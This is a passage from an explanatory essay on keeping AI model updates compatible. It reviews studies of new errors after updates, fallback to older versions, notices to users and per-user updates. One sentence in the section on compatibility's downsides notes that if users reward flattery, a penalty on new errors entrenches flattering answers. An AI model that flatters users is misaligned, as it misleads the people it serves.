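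In earlier tests by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, imitating the old classifier did worse than their simple penalty. This is probably because the old classifier had learned from only 200 examples and was a poor model to copy, whereas the old and new networks in Yan and colleagues' first test were equally good. An assistant with a few weeks of records is more like Bansal and colleagues' old classifier.

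*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches. One caps the negative flip rate and trains the best model within that limit, much like the caps on harm in constrained learning. The other keeps both the old and new models and chooses between their answers case by case. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), researchers have also blended the weights of the two models to reduce new errors while keeping the improvement.

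### Updates to language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that updating a language model can change many answers without improving its average score. After the same extra training, Llama 1 and Llama 2 both scored about 73% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, but Llama 2 got 10.3% of the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right.

The researchers trained a small set of additional weights for the new model. When the adapted model predicted the wrong next token (roughly, a word), they trained it towards the old model's prediction, and otherwise towards the new model's. This cut new errors by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the result combined knowledge from both versions. Compatibility therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. But on a set of school maths problems, where the old model solved only 3.4% and the new one 30.0%,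 the method lowered the new model's score to 27.0% and removed just 2% of the new errors.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama models as judges of search results. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a query, using the same instructions as its predecessor, and the researchers compared the grades with people's. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced 2.3% new errors, while moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini produced 28.0%.

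Yu and colleagues describe the second figure, 28%, as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer model got wrong. It must be a share of all grades, because accuracy fell by 20 to 22 percentage points, more than losing 28% of the correct grades could explain. The older model was right 56 to 60% of the time, so the newer model got wrong about half of the grades that the older one had right.

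With the other set of instructions, which had the models answer a list of questions about each passage, the same update produced only 11.5% new errors and slightly raised accuracy. Anyone who relies on a model for a particular task therefore has to test each update on that task. Undoing an update can also introduce new errors, sometimes more than the update did. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced 6.7% new errors, but returning to Llama 3 would produce 21.8%.

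If an updated system could recognise its new errors as they occurred, it could use the old version's answer or ask a person. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for warning signs of such errors in six updates of open models. In one case, the new version named the howler monkey instead of the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth. The new model's low confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often, but no sign worked everywhere.

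Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of about three out of 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points), and they chose the warning sign for that example after seeing the results. The old model also gets some of the returned cases wrong that the new one had got right, so a fallback can easily cause as many errors as it prevents.

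### When compatibility gets in the way

The main objection to compatible updates is that they preserve old mistakes and slow improvement. The compatibility score doesn't reward repeating a mistake, but training the new version to imitate the old one can. Echterhoff and colleagues recommend keeping the old wrong answer when the new version can't give a right one, because users may have learned to cope with it. They acknowledge that their method could also pass on the old version's biases, which they didn't study.

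The danger is greater when the training data are biased. If users reward flattery, flattering answers will count as correct, and a penalty on new errors will make the flattery harder to remove. Designers should therefore check a sample of the "correct" cases before protecting them.

The objection is strongest where nobody has adapted to the system. If no person or program relies on knowing where the system makes errors, a new error does no more harm than an old one of the same kind, and only the total matters. An assistant in its first month also has much to learn, and its users have formed few habits that an update could disrupt. Its designer could start with λ near zero and raise it as people come to depend on the system.

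Telling people who have adapted to a system about a change reduces accuracy less than making the new version imitate the old one. Notice is useful even if an update introduces no new errors. For example, the Elves' users who had started arriving early would probably have kept doing so after a fix until someone told them about it. But Bansal and colleagues point out that frequent updates would require constantly retraining users, and that developers often can't summarise a change in terms people understand. Cursor sometimes updates its coding agent every five hours, which is too often for anyone to usefully read a notice each time.

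The system could instead run both versions for a while and mark the cases where they disagree. In the example with 1,000 cases, a user who already checks the 100 old errors would have only 40 more to check, and would catch every new error.

Another option is to let users choose when to switch. This suits someone in the middle of a project, but the developer has to maintain several versions, and people who wait will face a larger change later. It is also a poor solution when the old version's mistakes harm other people. If Friday's delays waste colleagues' time, the user shouldn't be the only one to decide whether to keep them.

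Updating the system separately for each user avoids part of this conflict, because each update has to preserve only what that user relies on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that choosing the best form of personalised training for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13% on average, although the benefit varied widely.

Developers can also limit an update to the kinds of cases where it brings a large gain. Suppose that in the example the new version fixes 60 errors and introduces 10 on short meetings, but fixes 10 and introduces 30 on long ones. Using it only for short meetings gives 950 correct decisions instead of 930 and raises compatibility from 95.6% to 98.9%.

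This requires enough test cases of each kind. With a tenth as many, the new version would fix six errors on short meetings and add one. A result at least that favourable would occur about 6% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. Until there is better evidence, keeping the old version for short meetings spares users a change that may not help them.
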